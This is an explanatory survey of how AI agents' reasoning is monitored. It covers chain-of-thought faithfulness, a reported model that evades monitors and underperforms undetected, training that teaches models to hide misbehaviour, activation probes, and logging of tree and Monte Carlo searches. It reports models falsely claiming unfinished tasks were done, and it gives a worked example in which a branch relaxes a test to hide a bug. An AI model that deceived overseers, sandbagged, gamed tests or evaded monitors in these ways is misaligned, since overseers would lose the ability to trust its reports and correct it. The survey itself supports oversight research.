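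Some behaviour remained hard to detect. OpenAI reports very low monitorability on a test of whether models flatter users when judging the users' conduct. Other tasks were impossible because tools failed or information was missing, and the model misbehaved by claiming to have finished them. Guan and colleagues found that some chains of thought on these tasks showed no sign of the lie, and they suggest that such a simple lie probably needs no written reasoning.

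### Evidence that agents collect and do not use

A monitor can also look for bad reasoning where nobody suspects bad intentions. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains, such as identifying the ions in a solution. They report that agents ignored evidence in 68% of a sample of ReAct traces, which they used because those traces contain explicit reasoning.

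The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all now well behind the best models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the traces, including its own. It marked passages as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, updates or commitments, then linked them into a graph, much as the annotation schemes in the previous section do. A trace counted towards the 68% if its graph showed the agent getting a result and continuing without using it. The 68% is a share of traces, so the share of results that agents ignored could be much lower.

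On a sample of 25 traces, people agreed with the model's labels 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time. This suggests the labels are reliable, though the sample is small. Two experts also annotated 773 traces by hand, but they used a different scheme, so their annotations don't confirm the 68% figure.

The breakdown by type of task makes the figure harder to interpret. Agents ignored evidence in 60% of traces where they had to form and test hypotheses, and in 82% of traces where they mainly carried out a known procedure. Many results in a known procedure probably need no comment. For example, an agent that converts a file and gets a success message can reasonably move on. Agents revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26% of traces, but this figure is also hard to interpret because some agents may never have met any contrary evidence.

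A result can also influence a model that never mentions it, and detecting that influence requires changing the evidence. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) did this with newer agents. When the researchers withdrew the evidence for the expected answer, only 35% of runs stated that the data could not settle the question, and 84% of those runs still gave the expected answer. A monitor that took such a statement to mean the agent would withhold an answer would usually have been wrong. When the researchers reversed the evidence, 61% of runs followed it and 30% kept the original answer.

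*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) helps explain some of these failures. Its agents interpreted isolated pieces of evidence and revised their hypotheses reliably. They could also find the decisive observation in a full experimental record once someone told them what each possible cause predicted, but they couldn't derive those predictions themselves. An agent that passes over a crucial result in its trace may therefore not have recognised it as crucial.

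### Hints and invalid steps

The hint test comes from research on faithfulness, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). An experimenter asks a model the same questions with and without a hint and looks for cases where the hint causes the model to give the hinted answer. A faithful chain should mention the hint in those cases, but the chains in that paper didn't always do so. Chains may still be useful for monitoring despite this result, because copying an answer from a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model has little need to write about it. Guan and colleagues also used a version with an encoded hint, which takes the model more work to use.

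A chain can mention everything relevant and still be an invalid derivation. This is hard to test in ordinary prose, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, a set of computer-generated school maths problems. A program can check every step against a record of which quantities in the problem depend on which others. In one example, the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of salivary glands in each manatee are both 21. If a step should add the number of glands but adds the number of manatees instead, it gets the right number, but the program still rejects it because it used the wrong quantity.

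The researchers trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, using only valid traces, and then tested them on longer problems.

| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Invalid traces with no error in form or arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

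The last column covers only the invalid traces that came with correct answers. On problems within the training range, a correct answer nearly always came with a valid trace. On the longest problems, almost a third of correct answers came with an invalid trace, and a reader would have to compare about half of those traces with the problem to detect that they were invalid. A monitor that is reliable on familiar tasks might therefore become less reliable on harder ones, even if the model isn't trying to hide anything.

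Some of these correct answers were luck, since all arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23 and a program that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. But luck can't explain all of them, because at 23 operations the model was right in at least 30% of the cases where its trace was invalid. It gave correct answers with valid traces on 1,626 of 4,096 problems, so at most 2,470 traces were invalid, and 750 of those came with correct answers. The invalid traces probably still contained some useful computation.

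Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on corrupted traces. One model, trained on traces from entirely different problems, never wrote a valid trace, yet it answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly. A model trained to give only the answer got 88%. The traces didn't help on such problems, and the first model mostly answered without relying on them.

In a second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers scrambled the order of the tokens in roughly the first 30% of each training trace's sentences. The resulting model also never wrote a valid trace, but it got 75% of problems with 15 operations right, compared to 25% for the model with no trace. Text that a person can't read evidently helped the model solve the problems, although the rest of each trace stayed readable.

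### Are these tokens thinking?

Puduppully and colleagues conclude that a trace is an observation of the model's behaviour and does not directly measure its reasoning. One of them, Subbarao Kambhampati, is also the first author of a 2026 position paper against anthropomorphizing intermediate tokens as reasoning or thinking traces.

The case for this view starts with how developers train reasoning models. In published recipes such as the one for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, they reward the model for correct answers in the right format and don't check the content of the trace. This training favours any text that helps the model get the answer, whether or not the text is a valid argument. The model writes in sentences that resemble human reasoning because it learned from human writing. The phrase "Wait, let me check" doesn't by itself establish that the model checked anything, even though a reader naturally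 pictures someone checking.

This seems right as a warning about what one can infer from fluent prose, but it is less persuasive as a reason not to monitor. A trace is useful to a monitor if it helps predict what the agent will do, even if it isn't thinking or a valid argument. Puduppully and colleagues don't dispute that monitoring can be useful with imperfect traces. They acknowledge that their models are small and synthetic, and that their experiments don't measure whether a trace reflects the computation behind the answer.

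Others reply that some tasks are too long for a model to do without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument. A transformer, the standard design for language models, generates each token by passing information through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below. A model with 40 layers can therefore carry out about 40 rounds of computation in sequence before it has to produce a token. If a task needs 1,000 rounds, each dependent on the last, the model has to write intermediate results into its text and read them back.

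Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) define a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without such readable intermediate steps. The lower this depth is, the more of a long computation has to pass through the chain. Developers can calculate it from a model's design before seeing any output. However, a low depth doesn't guarantee that people can understand the text, which could still look like the "d9 k4 q" trace in the first section. It also doesn't help a monitor with actions that take little reasoning, such as claiming that a failed task is done.

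### When the action follows the chain

In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested how much an agent's actions depend on its chain of thought. Their agent had to move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones. Occasionally, a background job reported that it had toggled a file's lock, but not whether the file was now locked. The agent could work this out only by combining these reports with its earlier observations and commands.

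Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a locked file in 22.8% of its attempts when it had to act without reasoning, and in about 2% when it reasoned first. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% to between 3% and 5%. Removing all earlier reasoning from the prompt made little difference in short runs, as long as the model reasoned again before each action. In runs twice as long, keeping the earlier reasoning helped.

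The content of the chain mattered, since replacing it with an equally long string of dots brought no comparable benefit. Mouseli and Moayedi also tested this by making pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, having the model reason about each, and then swapping the reasoning. Across 114 pairs, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given the reasoning it had written for the locked version, but it did so in 43 pairs when given the reasoning from the unlocked version.

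This is good evidence that the chain influenced the action, and a reader of the swapped reasoning could have predicted many of those mistakes. But editing only the sentences that gave the file's lock status changed the move in just one pair. The model seems to have followed the chain's conclusions and plan, so a monitor should pay more attention to those than to the facts it lists.

A monitor should also be wary of thoughts that may be out of date. In some cases the model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, but a later announcement locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file anyway in 31 of 75 cases. With fresh reasoning, it still did so in 21, partly because it lost track of repeated switches between locked and unlocked.

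These results come from one small task and two models by the same developer, and nobody tested a monitor on them. The swap also changed little for Qwen3.5-9B when the agent had to account for a switch. Even where the action follows the chain, a model could have chosen a plan for reasons it never wrote down, written an innocent-looking argument for it, and then acted on that argument.

### GPT-6 Astra

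OpenAI's 2025 tests were fairly encouraging for the models of that time, but its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model in September, reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its own chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

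The more detailed system card for Astra attributes some of this to length. According to the card, as quoted in The Stack, Astra often produces "shorter CoTs that often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs". This fits the earlier finding that short chains are harder to monitor. The card describes the overall change as "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

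OpenAI stresses that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But the passage of the card quoted in the blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* also reports a decrease on the company's standard monitorability evaluations. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, unrelated text, and infers that the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This would fit the argument from serial depth, but many harmful actions need little reasoning.

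The overview also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with over 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI takes this as a sign of better alignment, which it may well be. But if the monitor that raised those flags relied on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from chains that no longer contain the evidence. Telling these explanations apart would require a measure of misbehaviour that doesn't use the chain, as in the outcome-property tests.

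The model's design may also have contributed to the loss of monitorability. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which run information through the same layers several times. A 40-layer model that loops three times can do about 120 rounds of computation per token instead of 40, so its opaque serial depth is about three times as high. The safety researchers Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the system card, OpenAI claims that the loss is mostly or entirely unrelated to this design, but the commentator doubts this. Comparing otherwise similar models with and without loops would help to settle the question.

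### Training against a monitor

A developer who finds misbehaviour in a model's chains might want to penalise those chains in training, but the model can avoid the penalty either by ceasing to misbehave or by misbehaving without writing about it. Training rewards both because the chain looks clean to the monitor in either case. If the misbehaviour also helps the model score well on the task, hiding it may earn more reward than stopping. The monitor then raises fewer alarms while the problem remains, and the developer has lost the means of noticing it.

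Guan and colleagues checked whether their tests would detect such a change. They rewarded one model for chains that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability fell sharply, mostly because the chains became much shorter, and some eventually consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". They penalized another model for mentioning three topics, including cheating on tasks. That model's monitorability fell on only one of the 13 evaluations, so a developer who ran fewer tests could easily have missed the decrease.

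Developers can also influence the chain without meaning to. A penalty for long reasoning encourages the model to leave things out. Training that rewards a certain style in final answers can also affect the chain, since the same model writes both. OpenAI therefore tries to treat the chain as a private workspace and avoids rewarding or penalising its content directly, though Guan and colleagues admit that this separation is incomplete.

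### Reading the activations

If the text becomes less informative, a monitor could look at the model's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it generates text. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from these numbers. The simplest kind computes

$$P(y = 1 \mid \phi) = \sigma(w \cdot \phi + b),$$

where $\phi$ is a list of activations, $w$ and $b$ are values learned from labelled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the model computes the activations anyway, a probe adds almost no cost.

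Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, built a probe to detect when an agent is going in circles, drifting off topic or getting stuck. They used Gemma 4 E4B, a small open-weight model, and took 2,560 activations from layer 28, averaged over the last ten tokens of each reasoning step. When the probe's estimated chance of trouble was above 0.55, the system added guidance to the agent's prompt. A second version instead prompted the model itself every two steps to assess whether it was on track, which added about 11% to the running time.

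The probe's best AUROC was 0.840, meaning it would rate a troubled step above a normal one 84% of the time, compared to 50% for guessing. But the researchers had only 35 labelled steps, 10 of them troubled. With 2,560 numbers per step, a classifier can separate 35 examples perfectly using a meaningless pattern, and this one did separate its training data perfectly. The 0.840 comes from held-out examples, which is stronger evidence, but it is also the best result from four layers, and the other three scored between 0.72 and 0.78. A later round of data collection found only three troubled steps, too few to compute an AUROC.

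A deeper problem is that the labels came from the second version of the system, in which the model assessed its own written steps. The probe therefore learned to predict what a reader of the text would conclude. It might do this with less compute than a reader would need, but the experiment can't show that it detects anything missing from the text. A monitor would need that ability if chains became less informative.

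The evidence that the guidance helped is also thin. Across six tasks, the probe improved quality by an average of 0.47 standard deviations, but the average falls to about 0.16 without the liar paradox task. The model judged the quality of its own work, there were only three runs per condition, and the scores sometimes improved when the system had not intervened. Khan and Khan also conclude that monitoring helps on open-ended tasks and not on structured ones, but their results don't support this. They report the probe's average effect on structured tasks as 0, although the two tasks in that group had effects of 0 and 0.73. They describe the work as a feasibility study, which is fair.

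Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments suggest a more general difficulty with probes. Their probes could often recover a file's lock status from Qwen3-8B's activations, but became much less reliable once a switch had made the last stated status out of date. Over all cases, they did about as well as a simple classifier that counted words in the prompt. Knowing the lock status was also not enough to predict the action. When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved files whose last stated status was "locked" and hadn't changed since. The model answers almost perfectly when asked about the status of such files, so a probe could correctly indicate that the model represents a file as locked just before the model moves it.

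## What does a tree-of-thought search leave for a monitor to read?

In a single chain of thought, a monitor learns about a rejected option only if the model wrote it down. In a tree-of-thought (ToT) search, the controller handles the options, so a developer can log them even if the model never mentions them. But the controller has to save the record, and a language model usually still scores the options.

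### How the search works

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao and colleagues treat each node as a partial solution $s = [x, z_1, \dots, z_i]$, where $x$ is the problem and $z_1, \dots, z_i$ are the thoughts so far. For the number puzzle they used breadth-first search, which goes through the tree level by level:

1. The controller starts with the bare problem, $S_0 = \{x\}$.
2. For each partial solution in $S_{t-1}$, the model generates $k$ candidate next thoughts. Together these give the candidate set $S'_t$.
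3. The evaluator, which here is the same model with a different prompt, gives each candidate a value $V_t(s)$.
4. The controller keeps the $b$ candidates with the highest values and drops the rest:

$$S_t = \arg\max_{S \subset S'_t,\ |S| = b} \ \sum_{s \in S} V_t(s).$$

5. After $T$ levels, the model writes an answer from the best partial solution left.

The model can generate candidates in separate samples or as one list. A list works better for short thoughts, because the earlier candidates are in the model's context, which helps it avoid repeating them. The evaluator can rate each candidate alone, or compare the candidates and vote for the best. Voting suits tasks like creative writing, where a partial solution is hard to rate.

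For crosswords, Yao and colleagues used depth-first search instead. The controller follows the most promising thought as far as it can. If the evaluator's value for a node is at or below a threshold, the controller prunes everything beneath that node, returns to the parent and tries the next option.

Depth-first search drops a node because its own value is too low, whereas breadth-first search drops it because $b$ others at the same level ranked higher. Breadth-first search can therefore discard a good candidate when $b$ others are better, and keep one rated "impossible" when fewer than $b$ are.

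### Two levels of the number puzzle

In an invented run, the controller searches for a way to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. It generates three candidates per node ($k=3$) and keeps two per level ($b=2$). The evaluator tries a few combinations of the remaining numbers and then picks a label.

| Node | Parent | Thought | Numbers left | Evaluator's reason | Label | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
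| n1 | root | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | (10 − 4) × 4 = 24 | sure | kept |
| n2 | root | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | 6 + 9 + 13 = 28; 6 × 9 − 13 = 41 | maybe | kept |
| n3 | root | 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | 10 + 13 + 13 = 36; 10 + 13 − 13 = 10 | impossible | dropped |
| n4 | n1 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4, 6 | 4 × 6 = 24 | sure | kept |
| n5 | n1 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8, 10 | 8 + 10 = 18; 8 × 10 = 80 | impossible | dropped |
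| n6 | n1 | 4 × 10 = 40 | 4, 40 | 40 − 4 = 36; 40 + 4 = 44 | impossible | dropped |
| n7 | n2 | 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 6 | 4 × 6 = 24 | sure | kept |
| n8 | n2 | 6 + 9 = 15 | 13, 15 | 13 + 15 = 28; 15 − 13 = 2 | impossible | dropped |
| n9 | n2 | 13 − 6 = 7 | 7, 9 | 7 + 9 = 16; 7 × 9 = 63 | impossible | dropped |

A third level would finish the puzzle from either n4 or n7. The evaluator underrated n2, since (13 − 9) × 6 is 24, but the controller kept it because the only other candidate for second place was rated lower. With $b=1$, the controller would have dropped n2.

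### The original results and later agents

In May 2023, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 fairly hard puzzles. A single chain of thought solved 4% of them, while ToT solved 45% with $b=1$ and 74% with $b=5$. About 60% of the chains had already failed after the first equation, a kind of mistake a search can recover from. Picking the best of 100 chains solved only 49%, even though it generated slightly more text than ToT with $b=5$.

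With GPT-4 generating thoughts and the weaker GPT-3.5 evaluating them, ToT still solved 64%, compared with 31% when the roles were reversed. On this puzzle, proposing good steps was harder than judging them. These results are mostly of historical interest because reasoning models now routinely search within their own text.

Some agents that run experiments use similar searches, with nodes much bigger than one equation. In *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), each node contains an experiment's plan, code and results. The system runs the code, marks the node as buggy or non-buggy, and later creates child nodes that try to debug or improve it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes the same kind of search, in which Claude Sonnet 4 writes the experiments and GPT-4o judges which working ones to extend. *AutoMind* (2025), an agent for data science, marks a buggy node as dead after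 too many failed repairs and chooses the next node by fixed rules with some randomness.

### A record for each node

OpenTelemetry's list of attributes has no field for a branch, so a developer who wants to log a search has to define some. This invented example shows two nodes from a search over ways to repair the calendar program, with $b=1$:

| Field | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
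| Identifier | c1 | c2 |
| Parent | root | root |
| Depth | 1 | 1 |
| Thought | "Line 41 leaves out the rule about centuries. I'll add it." | "The test is too strict about 1900. I'll relax it." |
| Score | 8 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 |
| Evaluator's reason | "Fixes the cause." | "Would hide the bug." |
| Status | kept | dropped |
| Rule applied | ranked 1st, limit 1 | ranked 2nd, limit 1 |
| Action taken | `edit_file("calendar.py", 41)`, exit code 0 | none |

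The record needs separate fields for the evaluator model's explanation of a score and the rule the controller applied to that score. If the evaluator rates each thought several times, as it did in the original puzzle experiments, the record should keep every rating, because an average of 5 could come from three middling ratings or from ratings that differ widely.

The record should include the action field for dropped nodes too. The AI Scientist-v2 runs a node's code before judging the node, so an abandoned branch may already have changed files or spent money. If an agent chooses nodes partly at random, the record should also include the random draw, because that alone may explain why the agent returned to one failed experiment and not another.

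With these fields, a program can answer several questions without interpreting any prose:

- What were the alternatives? The program lists the nodes with the same parent. The agent that fixed line 41 had also considered changing the test.
- When did the search abandon an option? The program looks up the level at which the status changed. In the puzzle, the controller dropped 4 + 9 = 13 at the first level, before trying anything beneath it.
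- Does the answer descend from a low-scored node? The program follows the parent links back to the root and takes the lowest score on the way. If the puzzle's answer came through n7, it would find the "maybe" at n2.

A low score among the ancestors is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show that anything is wrong. The step at n2 was good, and the evaluator scored it low because it didn't find a way to finish from there. This check also needs individual scores, which an evaluator that only votes for the best candidate doesn't provide.

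Other questions still require a person or another model to understand the text. A program can extract c2's score of 3, but it can't judge whether "Would hide the bug" is a good reason. It can detect that c1 led to an edit, but checking whether the agent made the change it described requires comparing the thought with the new line of code.

### Does moving decisions out of the model help?

Intermediate steps are readable language in both ToT and a single chain of thought, so the reason Yao and colleagues give for their claim that ToT makes a model's decisions more interpretable applies equally to both. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a better argument in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*. They distinguish reasoning, which proposes the next step, from control, which decides whether to accept it, check it, branch or go back. Software around the model can handle the control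 decisions, and people can then inspect them.

For a simple ToT controller, this seems right. The controller dropped the candidate 4 + 9 = 13 because of its rank, and an engineer can confirm this by changing the score and rerunning the selection step, without calling a language model. When a model writes "OK, go back" in a chain of thought, it is harder to check whether the stated reason was the real one.

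Some newer agents, though, let a model choose which node to extend. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026), a model called the scientist is given a compact view of the tree, with every node's identifier, score and hypothesis. It can also look up the code and output of any earlier node. It then chooses the node to extend and the hypothesis to test. The tree is still explicit data, but the reason for each choice is again in the model's reasoning. The researchers found that the scientist tended to pick the first candidate on its own list, so they had an external sampler draw one instead. A monitor reading a sensible scientific argument for the first hypothesis might have missed that its position in the list influenced the choice.

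It can even be unclear whether a language model or a fixed rule made a choice. According to the AI Scientist-v2 paper, a language model guides the choice between working experiments using metrics, training behaviour and plots. *FML-bench* (2026), which compares research agents, describes the same system as always picking the node with the best metric. The two papers may describe different versions or settings. The log should record which method the system used, because only a choice by a language model needs further explanation.

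### The evaluator's scores

A monitor can see from the score why the controller dropped a branch, but not why the evaluator gave that score. If the evaluator writes a reason, that reason is another chain of thought, with the same doubts about faithfulness. At n2, both calculations in the evaluator's reason are correct, so a reader who checked only those would not notice that the evaluator had missed the solution.

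A wrong score can make the search drop a correct branch without exploring it. In the crossword experiments, GPT-4 sometimes rated a correct word as impossible. For example, it treated "agend", an obsolete word, as a misspelling of "agenda". Every field in the record of such a node would accurately report what happened, so a monitor would see what looked like an orderly search ruling out a bad option.

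Yao and colleagues tested this by turning pruning off. The search then found the correct solution to 4 of the 20 crosswords, including 3 that the search with pruning could not solve within 100 steps. It did worse overall, because it wasted steps on hopeless branches and its rule for choosing a final answer submitted only one of the four solutions. A developer could occasionally let the controller explore a node it would have dropped, to get some idea of how often the evaluator is wrong.

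### Missing and repeated branches

Everything so far assumes that the controller saves the dropped nodes, but the algorithm doesn't require this. At each level the surviving candidates replace the previous set, and at the end the procedure returns one answer. A framework can therefore implement ToT correctly and keep only the winning path. For the puzzle, this path would be 13 − 9 = 4, 10 − 4 = 6, 4 × 6 = 24. A chain of thought that got every step right the first time would look identical, so a monitor could not tell from the path that the search had rejected anything.

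Storage limits don't justify discarding the record of a search on small problems. The original tree-of-thought search generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, and Yao and colleagues published their logs. Experiments produce far more data, but an agent can still keep a short entry for each attempt. *EvoScientist* (2026) stores the code of every attempt with its run status, logs and metrics. Its definition of this history doesn't include which earlier attempt each one came from, so a monitor with only those fields could list the alternatives but not draw the tree. One agent in FML-bench keeps even less, storing only its current best solution, with no tree or journal.

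Even a complete tree can make a search look broader than it was. In the puzzle, n4 and n7 both leave 4 and 6, so the two survivors are the same option reached in a different order. A program can catch this by comparing the remaining numbers, but with prose it would have to recognise that "I will now cancel the old slot" and "The original booking can go now" are the same plan. Repetition is common when the model samples its branches. In a creative writing test in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), eight ToT outputs contained only two or three distinct ones on average.

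*Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) deals with this by converting each node's text into a vector and merging nodes whose vectors are close. A merged node gets the highest, average or lowest score of its members. Merging keeps the search from exploring the same idea repeatedly, but it involves a judgement about meaning and could group "now cancel" with "not cancel", much as Drain did. A developer should therefore log the original nodes and their scores along with the merged ones.

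Comparing records from different systems is harder still. In *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem*, Sharon (2026) finds that ToT research uses inconsistent terminology and ad hoc implementations. A node may be an equation in one system and a full experiment in another, so a reader learns little from "ten branches explored" without knowing what counts as a branch.

### Atlas: a tree without a tree search

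People also need to be able to find things in the record. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a workspace for researchers who leave an agent running for an hour or more and then need to understand what it did. The workspace displays the run as a tree with the research goal at the root. Each node is one turn of the agent, and branches show directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out. Ruled-out paths have a recorded reason, and deferred paths remain open.

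Atlas, not a ToT controller, built this tree from the agent's turns. The agent repeats a cycle of five phases, and its prompts tell it to write lines beginning "Deferred" or "Ruled out" when it makes a decision. A deferred path is thus an option that the model says it considered, and it need not have been generated or scored beforehand. The prompts also affect the number of deferred options, because they call for two or three in each of two phases. The runs in the study averaged about 16 turns, or roughly three cycles, so those two phases alone would give some 13 to 19 deferred options. The actual average was 22. A model told to name alternatives may well name some that it never seriously considered.

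In the main study, 14 researchers each reviewed two runs on their own research questions, one in Atlas and one in a standard workspace with a chat log and a file viewer. Their median rating for how well they could see the agent's decisions was 6.0 out of 7 with Atlas and 3.8 with the standard workspace. All 14 preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why, and 13 reported a lower workload with it. Eight treated the deferred and ruled-out paths as a list of ideas they could return to.

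The chat log contained the same pursued, deferred and ruled-out paths, but participants often failed to notice them there. This is good evidence that saving dropped branches isn't enough if a reader has to find them in a long transcript. We can't tell how much of the benefit came from the tree, because Atlas also added six ways of arranging the papers, hypotheses and experiments from a run. All the measures were participants' own ratings, so the study can't show that they understood the runs more accurately.

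Six participants then used Atlas for about a week. One concluded from the chat summary that an experiment had succeeded, then found in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. Two others looked for the agent's reasons for choosing particular branches but found only the sequence of events. Suh and colleagues suggest also recording the criteria for each decision. If the agent writes those criteria itself, a monitor will still have to check whether the agent used them.

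## What does Monte Carlo tree search record, and does it explain the choice?

In Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the controller picks branches by arithmetic, whereas the agents in Atlas chose their own. A complete MCTS log therefore contains the exact reason for every pick. But that reason is a comparison of numbers calculated from rewards, which a language model often supplies.

### The four steps

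Rémi Coulom, a developer of Go programs, described and named MCTS in 2006. *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (2023) also credits Kocsis and Szepesvári, who published the usual rule for deciding what to try next in the same year. As *LLM-Based Test Case Generation in DBMS through Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) explains, the controller repeats four steps:

1. **Selection.** The controller starts at the root and keeps moving to the child with the highest score, until it reaches a leaf of the tree.
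2. **Expansion.** It adds one or more new nodes there.
3. **Simulation.** It runs a rollout from a new node, which ends in a reward.
4. **Backpropagation.** It passes the reward back up the path. Every node on the way gets one more visit and a new average.

The score in the selection step usually comes from a rule called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees):

$$\text{UCT}_i = Q_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

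$Q_i$ is the average reward of the trials that went through child $i$, $n_i$ is the number of those trials, and $N$ is the number of trials that went through its parent. The developer sets the constant $c$. The first term raises the score of children that have done well, and the second raises the score of children that the search has seldom tried. Because $\ln N$ grows with each trial through the parent, a child's second term rises slowly until that child gets another trial. A child with no trials has no defined score, so controllers usually try each child once before applying the rule.

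### One iteration

Suppose a controller searches for a way to repair the calendar program. Each trial starts with one of three edits, continues with whatever the model does next, and ends with ten tests. The reward is the share of tests that pass. After ten trials, with $c = 1.4$, the (invented) statistics are:

| Child | First edit | Trials $n$ | Average $Q$ | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
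| A | add the century rule to line 41 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.87 | 1.47 |
| B | replace line 41 with a call to a date library | 3 | 0.5 | 1.23 | 1.73 |
| C | relax the test for 1900 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.12 | 2.52 |

The controller tries C next, although C has the lowest average. A log line that reads "selected C" would therefore record exploration, and a monitor that took it for a preference would wrongly conclude that the agent had decided to weaken a test. To prevent this, the log should record the average and the bonus in separate fields. It should also include the value of $c$, because it can change the choice. With $c = 0.2$, the same counts and averages would give scores of 0.72 for A, 0.68 for B and 0.70 for C, and the controller would try A.

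Suppose the trial through C returns 1. C now has two visits and an average of $(0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7$, the highest of the three, but A still has the most visits. If the search stops here, a controller that picks by visits will add the century rule, and one that picks by average will relax the test. The log has to record which method the controller used, because the statistics are the same either way.

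Both rules are in use. According to *UNSAT Solver Synthesis via Monte Carlo Forest Search* (2022), AlphaZero, the program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself, takes the move with the most samples. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes XCIENTIST, a research agent that searches for ideas and takes the highest-scoring one from each search.

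Visit counts are usually a safer guide than averages. The search visits a child many times only if it keeps scoring well, whereas C's lead in the example depends on a single trial. If that trial had returned 0.8 or less, C's average would not have passed A's. A program can calculate such margins from the log, and a monitor would learn more from them than from knowing only that C came first.

LATS, the method of Zhou and colleagues, ends the search as soon as a trial completes the task. If passing all ten tests counts as success, LATS would stop at C's second trial and return the relaxed test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead describes LATS as running for a fixed budget, such as 50 to 200 iterations, and then taking the most visited child. If a log gives only the method's name, a reader can't tell how the search ended.

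### What the language model supplies

In Go, the rules determine the position after each move and who has won. An agent that repairs code or reschedules appointments has no such rules, so its developers have to decide what will provide the next state and the reward.

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) introduced Reasoning via Planning (RAP), in which the same language model proposes an action and then, as a "world model", predicts the state that would follow. In a maths problem, for example, an action could be a step in a derivation, and the new state would include its conclusion. The model simulates the entire trace, so nothing outside the model changes.

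The model also supplies RAP's rewards. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) gives the reward for step $i$ as

$$r_i = r_{i,1}^{\alpha} \cdot r_{i,2}^{1-\alpha}.$$

*Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains that the formula combines the likelihood of the action with a score for how well the predicted state fits the task, using a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a likely action (0.9) that leads to a poor state (0.1) gets a reward of 0.3, and so does an unlikely action (0.1) that leads to a good state (0.9). A log that keeps only the product can't distinguish these two cases.

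LATS runs its tests and searches in the real environment, so it doesn't need a world model. But a single language model still acts as the agent, evaluates its own progress and writes feedback. It evaluates by writing out some reasoning and ending with a score. If it has misread a patient's request, it may both propose the early cancellation and rate it highly.

Real trials also have side effects. When the controller tries C to explore, the agent actually edits the test. The controller can restore that file afterwards, but if a trial cancels a patient's old slot, someone else may book it before the controller can undo the cancellation. A monitor for harmful actions therefore has to treat every LATS trial as an action, even on a branch that the search later drops. In RAP, nothing happens outside the model until the search is over.

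Researchers also use MCTS to produce training data. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (Sarch, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses it to search for chains of reasoning about images. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) uses it on a maths problem. That paper proposes training models on written-out searches, which it calls Meta-CoT.

| System | Node | Source of the reward | Where a trial runs |
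|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | an action and the predicted state | the model that proposed the action | in the model's predictions |
| LATS | the actions and results so far | the environment and the agent's own model | in the real environment |
| Sarch and colleagues | a reasoning step tied to a point in an image | a judge that compares the final answer with the correct one | in generated text |
| Xiang and colleagues | a partial solution | the share of 128 completions that reach the correct answer | in generated text |
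| XCIENTIST | a research idea made of components | a model that rates the idea | nowhere: the rating replaces the trial |

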